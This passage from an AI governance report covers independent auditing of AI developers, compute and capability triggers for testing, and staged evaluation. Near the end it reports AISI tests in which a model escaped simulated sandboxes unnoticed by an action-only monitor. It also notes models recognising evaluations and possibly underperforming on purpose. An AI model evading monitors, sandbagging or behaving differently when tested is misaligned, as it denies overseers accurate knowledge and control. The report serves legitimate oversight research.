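AI developers that choose and pay their own auditors create the same conflict of interest. The Gujarat results suggest that certification, rotation and the threat of losing a license may not be enough to overcome it, and that a very low price is a warning sign. Anyone offered an AAL-1 audit for $50,000, a sixth of the lowest estimate, has reason to ask which parts of the work the auditors will skip.

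Back-checks would work well for automated evaluations. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tasks on the same version of the model. For the agent test described earlier, which used $20,000 of computing, this would cost about $4,000 plus staff time. The developer would have to keep that version available with the same settings, because otherwise a difference in scores might only reflect a change in the model.

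Other audit findings are much harder to check this way. Two laboratories measuring the same chimney can expect similar readings, but two honest teams may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. If auditors earned more for agreeing with the second team, they would have a reason to guess its opinion and repeat it. Paying auditors for accuracy therefore suits test scores better than judgments about a company's practices.

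Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of examiners. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were working in Gujarat. If only three organizations can test a model for a particular danger, the developer can easily build good relationships with all of them. Random assignment would still stop the developer from picking the most lenient one, but it would protect less well.

The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that was willing to act. Gujarat's regulator could fine plants, close them or have their electricity cut off, and it often imposed penalties. A truthful report about an AI developer might change very little if no one with similar powers reads it. Duflo and colleagues raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether companies would accept a compulsory fee. They also caution that the results may not apply to other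 industries.

### Who could pay instead

Kalkar and colleagues compare the current AI market to the credit rating market before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Six AI developers have promised the White House that they will hire their own auditors, and developers that do this can shop around in a similar way.

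The paper's alternative is a compulsory fund. Developers would pay fees on a sliding scale, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them as they completed agreed stages of the work. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for finding more failures, since a bonus would give them a reason to exaggerate. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

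Compulsory fees have precedents. US public companies fund the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees toward the government's review of their products since 1992. Neither arrangement quite matches the AI proposal, because the first pays for supervision of auditors and the second for review by a public agency. But both show that an industry can pay for scrutiny without each company choosing who carries it out.

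A voluntary fund could start sooner. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members and make the first payment. This would give evaluators a steadier income than philanthropy, which the article calls unpredictable and insufficient, and weaken the link between a developer's payment and its own evaluation. But the Forum is the developers' association, and they could collectively stop paying if they disliked the results.

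Funding an examiner through a trust only partly frees it from relying on the company it examines. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, through a trust, initially with $130 million over six years. Meta can't take that money back, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta for further payments.

Insurers could also fund examinations. Brundage and colleagues think insurers have promising incentives because an insurer that underestimates a risk may have to pay for the mistake. This incentive is strongest for losses that the policy covers. If a policy pays out at most $100 million, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $100 million accident, so the insurer has little financial reason to investigate which of the two could happen. An insurer's examination is therefore better suited to ordinary commercial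 failures than to catastrophes.

A public authority could also appoint private auditors. Stein and colleagues expect such auditors to care more about quality, because the authority decides whether to use them again. But many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting work. Customers in high-stakes industries could pay for audits too, since they need to know whether the systems they buy are safe.

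Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these models, because there is little evidence on how well they work. In January 2026 they urged the field to make progress on alternatives by the end of the year. A compulsory fund with outside assignment comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, but it needs legislation. Until such a law is passed, a company can copy parts of the model by letting someone else choose the auditor and paying the whole fee in advance.

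### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

The main objection to strict independence rules is that they could exclude most of the people who know how to do the work. Qualified examiners are already scarce, and many experts in the field own shares in the leading developers. Brundage and colleagues add that former employees of private companies may struggle to sell their shares quickly.

Limits on revenue cause a similar problem. In other fields, regulators often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A firm that earned all its fees equally from six AI developers would get 16.7% from each, exceeding both limits. To meet the 15% limit, it would need a seventh client of the same size, and there may not be seven frontier developers looking for an auditor. The firm could take on other kinds of work, or regulators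 could set a higher limit.

Strict independence rules might reduce outside testing. Under the EU code, a developer that searches early but can't find a qualified independent evaluator may go ahead without one, provided it takes the extra uncertainty into account. If the definition of independence excluded nearly everyone, developers could use this exception more often.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor holds no shares directly in the company, while other team members may hold some if they disclose them. Someone who recently left the company could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. They acknowledge that a lead auditor might then put their name to work the subcontractor did. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

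This compromise is reasonable for tasks that somebody else can check. A former employee can help set up a test of a model's hacking skills, and a colleague can rerun it. It would be much riskier to let the same person judge whether their former managers took safety seriously.

Disclosing shareholdings also doesn't address friendships and shared assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite research from the Center for Democracy & Technology that found many evaluators have close social ties to developers' staff and similar views about AI risk. These evaluators may all overlook the same problem even if they are all honest. Bringing in people from other fields, such as accident investigators or financial auditors, would help with this and enlarge the pool of evaluators.

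### Insiders see more, outsiders can say more

Independence can also conflict with depth of access. A university researcher who buys access to a public model can publish almost any result, but can't see how the developer monitors its own AI agents. An evaluator inside the company can examine the monitoring software and question the engineers who built it. In return, the evaluator probably has to sign a confidentiality agreement and depends on the company for continued access.

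*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for more of this inside work. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to systems, staff and documents similar to what employees doing comparable work have. METR did the first one, inside Anthropic, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring, which someone testing the public product could not have looked for.

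Being on the premises doesn't guarantee full access, however. During METR's later investigation at OpenAI, the evaluators couldn't query the model involved in the incident. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already arisen over what those evaluators may publish.

Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would let insiders speak more freely. Evaluators would receive any information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep control of the text. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the redactions were material to the conclusions. If the developer ignored a serious concern, the evaluators could take it to the board or another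 oversight body.

These terms deal with editing and access better than with familiarity. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, much like AAL-3 audits. Evaluators need that time to understand a complicated company, but they may also become friendly with its staff and accept the staff's explanations too easily. Gujarat limited audit firms to three consecutive years at the same plant, but replacing an embedded team that often would lose much of what it had learned.

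A second team could reduce this problem. The embedded evaluators would still collect the evidence, but people with no continuing relationship with the developer would periodically recheck a random sample of it. The second team would need access to confidential records, but only for a few weeks at a time. It should publish its own conclusions so that readers can see where the two teams disagree.

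## Defining a trigger that fires at the right time

An independent examiner with good access may still arrive too late, for example three months after a model with dangerous hacking skills went on sale. The trigger determines when the examiner arrives, and many triggers are too vague to be much use. If a developer promises extra testing whenever a model becomes "much more capable", its managers can decide what meets that description, who does the testing and when.

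A more usable trigger might require the head of safety to order an outside evaluation within five business days if any version of the model, including one still in training, solves 40% of the tasks in a named hacking test. Until the evaluators finish, nobody else outside the company could use the model.

The developer can observe this trigger early enough to change plans. It has a stated threshold, so two people looking at the same score will agree on whether it has fired. It also specifies who must act and by when. However, a developer could game it, for instance by running the test with poor elicitation so that the model scores 35%.

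### Six things a trigger can measure

Any rule can name a responsible person and a deadline. The other qualities depend largely on what the trigger measures.

| Trigger | When someone can observe it | How a developer could game it | Example of a stated value | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | Move work into stages that the rule doesn't count | 10²⁵ operations | The developer and whoever supplies the chips |
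| Benchmark score | During training | Use weak elicitation or an easy test | 40% of tasks solved | The developer, unless outsiders run the test |
| Elapsed time | Years ahead | Do a hurried examination on the due date | Six months since the last full assessment | Anyone who knows the date of the last one |
| Development stage | Before each stage begins | Call a release a "preview" | First use by the company's own staff | The developer, until release |
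| User access | Before a launch; user numbers only afterward | Expand in small steps | First outside customer, or 45 million monthly users | The developer; the public sees launches |
| Reported event | After something has gone wrong | Don't look, or classify the event as minor | One event of a listed kind | The people affected and anyone they tell |

Elapsed time is the hardest trigger to game, but it has no connection to risk. In six months, a developer might make no important changes or release three new models. Reported events come late, but they can reveal a danger nobody thought to test for, provided the rule specifies how serious an event must be. The figure of 45 million users comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms of that size to assess the risks they pose to society.

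A developer therefore needs several triggers that fail in different ways. Training compute, the trigger regulators have used most prominently, shows how a good trigger can get worse.

### The case for training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 chips a little over five weeks. Developers have to plan and pay for a run of that size in advance, so they know before it starts whether it will cross a threshold.

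Outsiders can also check the total. A cloud company, for example, can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the training data or the model's design. Compute also seemed hard to game, because a developer that used less of it with the same methods would get a less capable model. Since costs rise with compute, a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for the final training run would cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, on optimistic assumptions about prices.

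Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter, because it is a very crude measure of risk. More compute usually reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean more capability, and more capability usually means more risk, but each of these links is loose. A developer that crossed the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needed.

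As described in 2024, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can try to show that the model doesn't pose such a risk. A false alarm therefore does fairly little harm, which makes a crude measure such as training compute easier to accept.

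### What a compute threshold misses

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the initial run in which a model learns from a large body of data. Fine-tuning, the training that follows, usually took about 1% as much compute, and remeasuring compute for every fine-tuned version would have been a lot of work for little benefit. They warned that compute would become a worse filter if pre-training became less important, but they expected any such change to be gradual.

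From late 2024, developers made much heavier use of reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the effect in an article written with Google DeepMind staff. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% and its reasoning model o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o.

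Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and then uses 10% more for reasoning training. The total, 8.8 × 10²⁴, is still below the EU threshold, even if the model has improved as much as GPT-4o did.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, causes a similar problem. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If a rule counts only the compute used to train the small model, it misses most of the compute that made the model capable. A developer can then stay below the threshold without giving up much capability, so compute thresholds are easier to get around than they looked in 2024.

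A training-compute threshold also misses improvements that come from how people use a model, because these add no training compute. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Tools can also improve what a model does. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep system, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software vulnerability.

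Goemans and colleagues observe that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. This suggests a different trigger. Developers could retest an existing model whenever they offer users ten times as much computing per task or add a tool that lets the model act on other computers.

Training compute is still useful as an early warning. Epoch AI expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute, and no other measure of capability is available before training begins. Crossing the compute threshold is a reason to look more closely at a model, but some models below it may be just as capable.

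### Effective compute

Effective compute is meant to account for better training methods as well as raw compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a new model as having four times the effective compute of an old one if it performs as well on relevant tasks as the old one would have with four times the training compute. A simple way to calculate growth in effective compute is to multiply the growth in raw compute by the gain in efficiency.

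Suppose a developer's raw compute grows fourfold each year, roughly the industry's rate when Heim and Koessler wrote, and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive each year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 each year. A trigger set at fourfold growth in effective compute would fire after log 4 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.56 years, or a little under seven months. A fourfold trigger on raw compute alone would fire after a full year, by which time effective compute would have grown twelvefold.

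This calculation is only as accurate as its estimate of efficiency. A developer can count operations, but it has to infer efficiency from how well models perform, and the estimate depends on which tasks it chooses. Anthropic's 2025 policy described measuring effective compute as an open research question. Anthropic also had no reliable way to convert later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, into the same unit, so it used a calendar limit for those.

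### Anthropic's fourfold rule, 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing training before a model became too capable for the security measures protecting it (Anthropic, 2023). To keep that commitment, Anthropic had to test models during training. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on a later version, quotes the original rule, which required testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

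Anthropic had difficulty with the three-month interval. After a year, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some had lacked basic elicitation techniques. In one area, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the promised sixfold safety buffer between the model and the dangerous level of capability. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality.

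The new version also split the work into two steps. Anthropic would "routinely" make a preliminary check, and carry out a full assessment if it found a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that "routinely" sets no deadline, and argues for a full assessment at least every six months. The criticism is fair because a trigger can't fire until somebody checks it. The rule was still in the May 2025 version, which also let a designated official order a full assessment at any time.

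In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) rewrote the whole policy, partly because its preset capability levels had proved more ambiguous than expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

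The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July, and Anthropic listed it as the latest on December 2. It no longer contains the fourfold rule. Instead, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

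The current rule has clearer publishing deadlines but vaguer thresholds. It doesn't quantify "significantly more capable", and the 30 days begin only when Anthropic decides that a model qualifies. If the company took two months to decide about an internal model, it could publish on day 90 and still meet the deadline. The regular reports limit the damage from a slow decision, but much could change in the six months between them.

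In Anthropic's defense, a numerical threshold is of little use if nobody can reliably measure whether it has been crossed. The company has had trouble even with its numerical threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which it defines partly as a doubling of the rate of progress. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the efficiency, effective compute grows ninefold, and a year at double speed would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic clarified or revised this threshold in April and again in July, and acknowledged that it was difficult to put into practice.

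*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research center GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But it notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself.

### Measure 1.2 of the EU code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, links lighter checks to deeper ones. Under Measure 1.2, developers that sign the code run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, compute used at run time, or the tools and permissions the model has.

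These evaluations don't have to meet the code's full standards for model testing, so developers can run them often. They are one of three sources of warning, along with monitoring of the model after release and information about serious incidents. Depending on what they learn from these sources, developers must broaden or deepen their assessment, or carry out a full one.

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. Developers must do this at least once before putting a model on the market, and again under certain conditions afterward, though they can reuse earlier work that is still valid.

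For example, a developer might run a $500 hacking test at the end of pre-training and find that the score has doubled since the last model. It could broaden the assessment by testing related skills, such as writing convincing phishing emails. It could also deepen the assessment by giving experts two weeks to get the best performance they can out of the model. If the experts use the model to break into a realistic network, a full assessment is necessary.

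The code lets developers choose their own trigger points, but they must describe and justify them in a written safety framework. The EU's AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the developer confirming the framework, so officials can question a poor choice. The framework must also estimate when the developer's models will first exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far. A developer that expects this in March can book outside evaluators in January.

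Measure 1.2 doesn't specify how bad a result must be before a developer has to investigate further. Developers should set that threshold before running the test. Otherwise, staff who want to release the model on time can dismiss a worrying score by deciding the test was unfair.

### Matching the checks to the rate of change

How often something should be checked depends on how quickly it can change. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine scheduled reviews of governance with reviews after releases and continuous monitoring of live behavior. They warn that an audit conclusion about a live system can become misleading within days or weeks.

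If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, and each check is certain to find it, it goes unnoticed on average for half the interval between checks. That is six months with a yearly review and twelve hours with a daily check. A developer that adjusts its safety filters every week will use 52 versions in a year, and a yearly audit might examine only one of them.

Checking everything daily would waste money, however. A company's board is unlikely to become careless overnight, so auditors would learn very little by interviewing its members every day. A daily automated check can't show whether managers take warnings seriously, so it can't replace the yearly review.

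Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and to withdraw those conclusions automatically when the conditions change. For example, auditors might conclude that a model's safeguards are adequate as long as the developer keeps the same filter and doesn't let the model run code. Software could compare the live settings with those conditions every hour and report any difference to the auditors, who would then decide whether the change was large enough to require a new assessment.

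### How triggers fail

A threshold can be so high that it never fires. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, nobody had officially reported such a model. The US government had designed the threshold to catch future models, which are the most likely to have unexpected capabilities, so this wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the threshold would have been useless to an official who wanted to examine models already in use.

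Thresholds also go out of date. If efficiency triples each year, a developer can match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it, for instance if models of a certain size turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper computing brings in many small developers. If the threshold is too low, regulators and developers spend time on models that pose little risk.

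One way to choose a trigger value is to apply it to past models. A proposed benchmark trigger is probably too high if it would not have fired before the last three serious problems, and probably too low if it would have fired for every minor update.

Developers can also pass a threshold in small steps without setting off the trigger. Suppose each new model has 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before, and the trigger is a fourfold increase. If the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, the trigger never fires, even though effective compute grows nineteenfold over five releases. If it compares each model with the last one that had a full assessment, the increases are 1.8, 3.2 and 5.8 times, and the trigger fires at the third release. Anthropic's 2025 policy used this safer comparison.

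The same thing can happen with user access. A product that gains 10% more users every week has about 140 times as many after a year, even though no single week stands out. Small changes of different kinds can also add up. A developer might add a tool, allow longer reasoning and improve the prompts, with each change too small to count on its own. Goemans and colleagues note that many advances come from such combinations, so the developer should periodically test the whole system as customers use it.

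A trigger's failure is hardest to detect when only the developer can see whether the trigger has been met. If a company uses a powerful model internally, outsiders may not know that the model exists, let alone that it has passed a threshold. The company can also delay measuring the model if it fears the result.

An advantage of using training compute as a trigger is that a cloud company can report unusually large training runs, unless the developer owns its chips. Employees are another safeguard. Anthropic's current policy requires it to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of its staff and to let staff report suspected violations anonymously. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. These measures make it harder to hide that a trigger has fired, but they may not help if nobody checked whether it had.

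A regulator could deal with this by requiring developers to record each trigger's value on fixed dates, even when it is well below the threshold, and to send the record to someone outside the company. A missing entry would then be a reason to ask questions, and an auditor could later compare the recorded values with the original test results.

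## What to do when a model becomes more capable

When a capability trigger fires, the developer knows only that a new model might be able to do something dangerous, and has to find out whether it can, usually with a release date approaching. It makes sense to start with a cheap automated test and move on to slower, more expensive work only if the results justify it.

Leading developers already work in roughly this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how they compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they have already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test for "bottleneck" skills, which experts think attackers currently lack. They may also simulate a large part of an attack, with some volunteers using the model and others working without it. Developers don't always follow this order and may run several parts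 at once.

The table gives a five-step version. "Stop" means the developer can go straight to the release decision unless a rule requires it to bring in outsiders first.

| Step | Usual time | Stop if | Escalate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run an automated screen | Hours to days | Every relevant score is no higher than that of a model already judged safe | Any relevant score rises clearly or is strangely low |
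| 2. Compare the score with the threshold, less a safety margin | Minutes | The score is below the reduced threshold | The score reaches the reduced threshold |
| 3. Repeat the test with stronger elicitation | Days to two weeks | The score levels off well below the threshold | The score comes close to the threshold, or is still rising when the budget runs out |
| 4. Bring in domain experts and outside evaluators | Four weeks or more | Both find that the model lacks something an attacker would need | They find no such gap, or they disagree |
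| 5. Decide on release and on any wider audit | Days | The model is acceptably safe even without its safeguards | The case for release depends on safeguards or security that no outsider has checked |

### Start with an automated screen

Automated evaluations suit the first step because they are fast, cheap and easy to repeat. A developer can run a $500 question test on every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), but could not have a team of virologists test each one. If the developer keeps the tasks and settings the same, a change in the score probably reflects a change in the model.

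Some developers save more by running part of a benchmark first and the rest only if the early scores are close to a level of concern. Early in training, when benchmarks may reveal little about a model, developers can measure its perplexity (how well it predicts text) on scientific or technical writing.

How early to start testing depends on the danger. A petty criminal can't misuse a model before its release, so tests for that kind of misuse can wait until release is near. But a model that acts on its own or deceives its testers could cause harm inside the company, and a well-funded attacker might steal the weights before training ends. The Frontier Model Forum suggests these dangers may need attention during development.

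The developer can usually stop testing if the new model scores no higher on any relevant test than a model already judged safe. The main exception is a model with a new kind of ability. For example, a model that can interpret live video might help a novice in a laboratory even if it does worse than its predecessor on written biology questions. So before anyone relies on the scores, experts should consider what an attacker could do with the new ability.

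A surprisingly low score is also a reason to continue. If a model does much worse than the rest of its series, the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

Breaking into a test network shows that a model can break into that network, unless it cheated or remembered a leaked solution. Someone should check for both, and it is usually enough to read the record of the run and try the model on a few new tasks.

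A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, but it may also have refused the task, hit a software bug, run out of tokens or needed a tool that a real attacker would have. Charnock and colleagues call a dangerous ability that evaluators miss a "false negative", and argue that deeper access helps reduce these errors. They add that more time and resources can also reduce false alarms, because evaluators can rerun tests and understand the results better.

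A model can also fail a test by chance. If it fails a task 50 times in a row, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would be almost certain to succeed at least once.

A low score justifies stopping there only if the developer has good reason to think the test would have revealed the ability. One check is to run the test on an older model that has already shown the ability elsewhere. If that model also fails, the problem is probably in the test.

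### Leave a safety margin

The rule in the earlier example requires an outside evaluation once a model solves 40% of the tasks in a hacking test. A model might score 30% on a quick screen of 100 tasks. If the tasks are independent, chance could account for about nine points either way, so the model's true score might be as high as 39%.

The quick screen also used simple prompts and a small token budget. If better elicitation added ten points to the previous model's score, it may well do the same for this one. Allowing for both chance and weak elicitation gives a margin of about 20 points, so the company should escalate at 20%, and this model goes on to the next step. A larger test would allow a smaller margin, because with 400 tasks chance would account for only about 4.5 points.

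The margin should also allow for improvements after release, because users often find better prompts and tools within months. The Forum suggests widening the margin or treating the result as valid for a limited time.

A model that scores below the reduced threshold usually needs no further assessment. Many developers also require a fuller assessment when a model improves by a set amount, however far its score is from the threshold. This is a useful precaution because a sudden jump may bring abilities that the benchmark doesn't cover.

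### Repeat the test with stronger elicitation

The next step is to test the model under conditions a capable attacker could arrange. Evaluators can use a version that rarely refuses, improve the prompts, add tools, train the model further on relevant examples and let it work for longer.

At a minimum, the EU code (Samwald and colleagues) requires developers' elicitation to match both the skills of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario and the way developers expect customers to use it. If the scenario involves a criminal gang with experienced programmers, evaluators need similar skills. If customers will be able to run code with the model, evaluators must be able to do so too.

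In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much working time affects a model's performance. Evaluators usually fix the number of tokens a model may use on each task, but *More compute, more capability* describes experiments in which AISI gave leading models budgets ranging from small to very large. The tests covered cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. The researchers recorded how success, reliability and the hardest solvable task changed as the budget grew.

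Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks needed up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25%. On a test of expert-level academic questions, performance improved by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million.

Raising the token budget had a larger effect on long tasks. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon for hacking from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

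A fixed token budget affects long tasks most because they use the most tokens. AISI compared 78 hacking tasks with 211 software engineering tasks from METR. An agent typically needed thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute and millions for one that would take an hour. It would need billions for a task that would take a week. An evaluator who allows 2 million tokens per task may therefore learn almost nothing about whether the model can carry out a week-long attack.

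Extra compute doesn't help on every task. On a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are greatest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. It tested the link between human time and tokens only in hacking and software engineering, and individual tasks varied a lot.

The token budget used in testing also affects estimates of how long a result stays valid. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the time horizon for hacking doubled every 4.7 months. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper, which would mean doubling about every 2.9 months. A developer relying on tests with the smaller budget might expect the horizon to quadruple in nine months when it would take six.

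Large token budgets are expensive. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost up to $12,500 with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and up to $250,000 with 50 million. The developer can save most of that by running every task with the smaller budget first and using the larger one only for tasks the model failed. If it failed 60 tasks, one attempt at each with the larger budget would add at most $30,000.

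The developer can stop if extra compute no longer raises the score, the score is still well below the threshold, and the records show real failures instead of refusals or bugs. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so the developer should escalate.

### Bring in domain experts

A high score doesn't always mean a model would help an attacker much. Domain experts can work out what currently prevents an attack and test whether the model removes that obstacle. For a biological weapon, the obstacle might be practical laboratory skill. If novices using the model are still much worse than a trained virologist at fixing a failed experiment, the obstacle probably remains.

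This work usually takes a few days to a couple of weeks. The developer can stop if the model clearly lacks a skill that every plausible version of the attack requires. However, experts may choose the wrong skill to test, and an attacker might combine a model good at ideas with another good at practical details.

If no obstacle remains, the developer should add safeguards as a precaution or simulate the attack. In a simulation, novices attempt a harmless version of the main steps, some with the model and some with only ordinary resources. Suppose 20 of 50 people succeed with the model and 10 of 50 succeed without it. The model appears to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the real effect could plausibly be between about 2 and 38 points.

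Simulations can therefore be expensive and inconclusive. The Forum suggests developers might run them periodically to assess the general level of risk and use the results to interpret cheaper tests of individual models.

### The EU duty to use outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5 of the EU code, a developer that has signed the code must usually have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to its own staff, as part of the full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. The code allows two exemptions, but low internal scores alone don't remove this duty.

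The first applies if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for instance one that has already passed a full assessment. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm in question. The new model must also score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk, and have no other known difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could make it materially more dangerous. The developer must leave a wide enough margin for uncertainty, so a model that has just set off a capability trigger will rarely qualify.

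The second exemption is for a developer that searches early but can't find a qualified evaluator. The code's example is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A regulator should ask to see the terms of the call, because a developer that offers three days of access and no computing budget may well receive no applications.

Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and good information security. The developer must give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the model's written reasoning, some of its internals and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also provide engineering support, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and relevant information such as past test results. It may not store or analyze the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests if this would undermine the evaluation, unless the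 evaluators expressly agree. This restriction makes it harder for the developer to train its next model on the test questions.

The evaluators must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix bugs, run the tests and analyze the results. The code usually sets a minimum of 20 business days for this. With a 20-day public call, the total is eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations. A developer should therefore start looking for evaluators while the model is still in training.

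If outside evaluators get a higher score than the developer's own team, the developer should use the higher score until someone explains the difference. The internal team may have given the model too few tokens.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5.2

AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, a recent example of outside testing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses AISI's pre-release tests to track how easily monitors can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. It reports that many of the properties that make detection possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

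AISI had a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes an experiment in which researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but couldn't read their reasoning.

In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. The 45% figure is more relevant if an attacker can get around refusals. Neither figure measures how often the model would try to escape without instructions. The monitor caught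 almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

A developer with this result should test its own monitors before letting staff use the model widely, and not rely on a monitor that sees only actions. Anthropic still launched the model. Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing its system card (a developer's published account of a model and its tests) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on November 11. The card included a METR report on the model's capabilities. AISI did not publish *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) until December 2, so customers didn't have its findings in this form at launch.

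### When a model recognizes the test

In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use, so a good result is less convincing.

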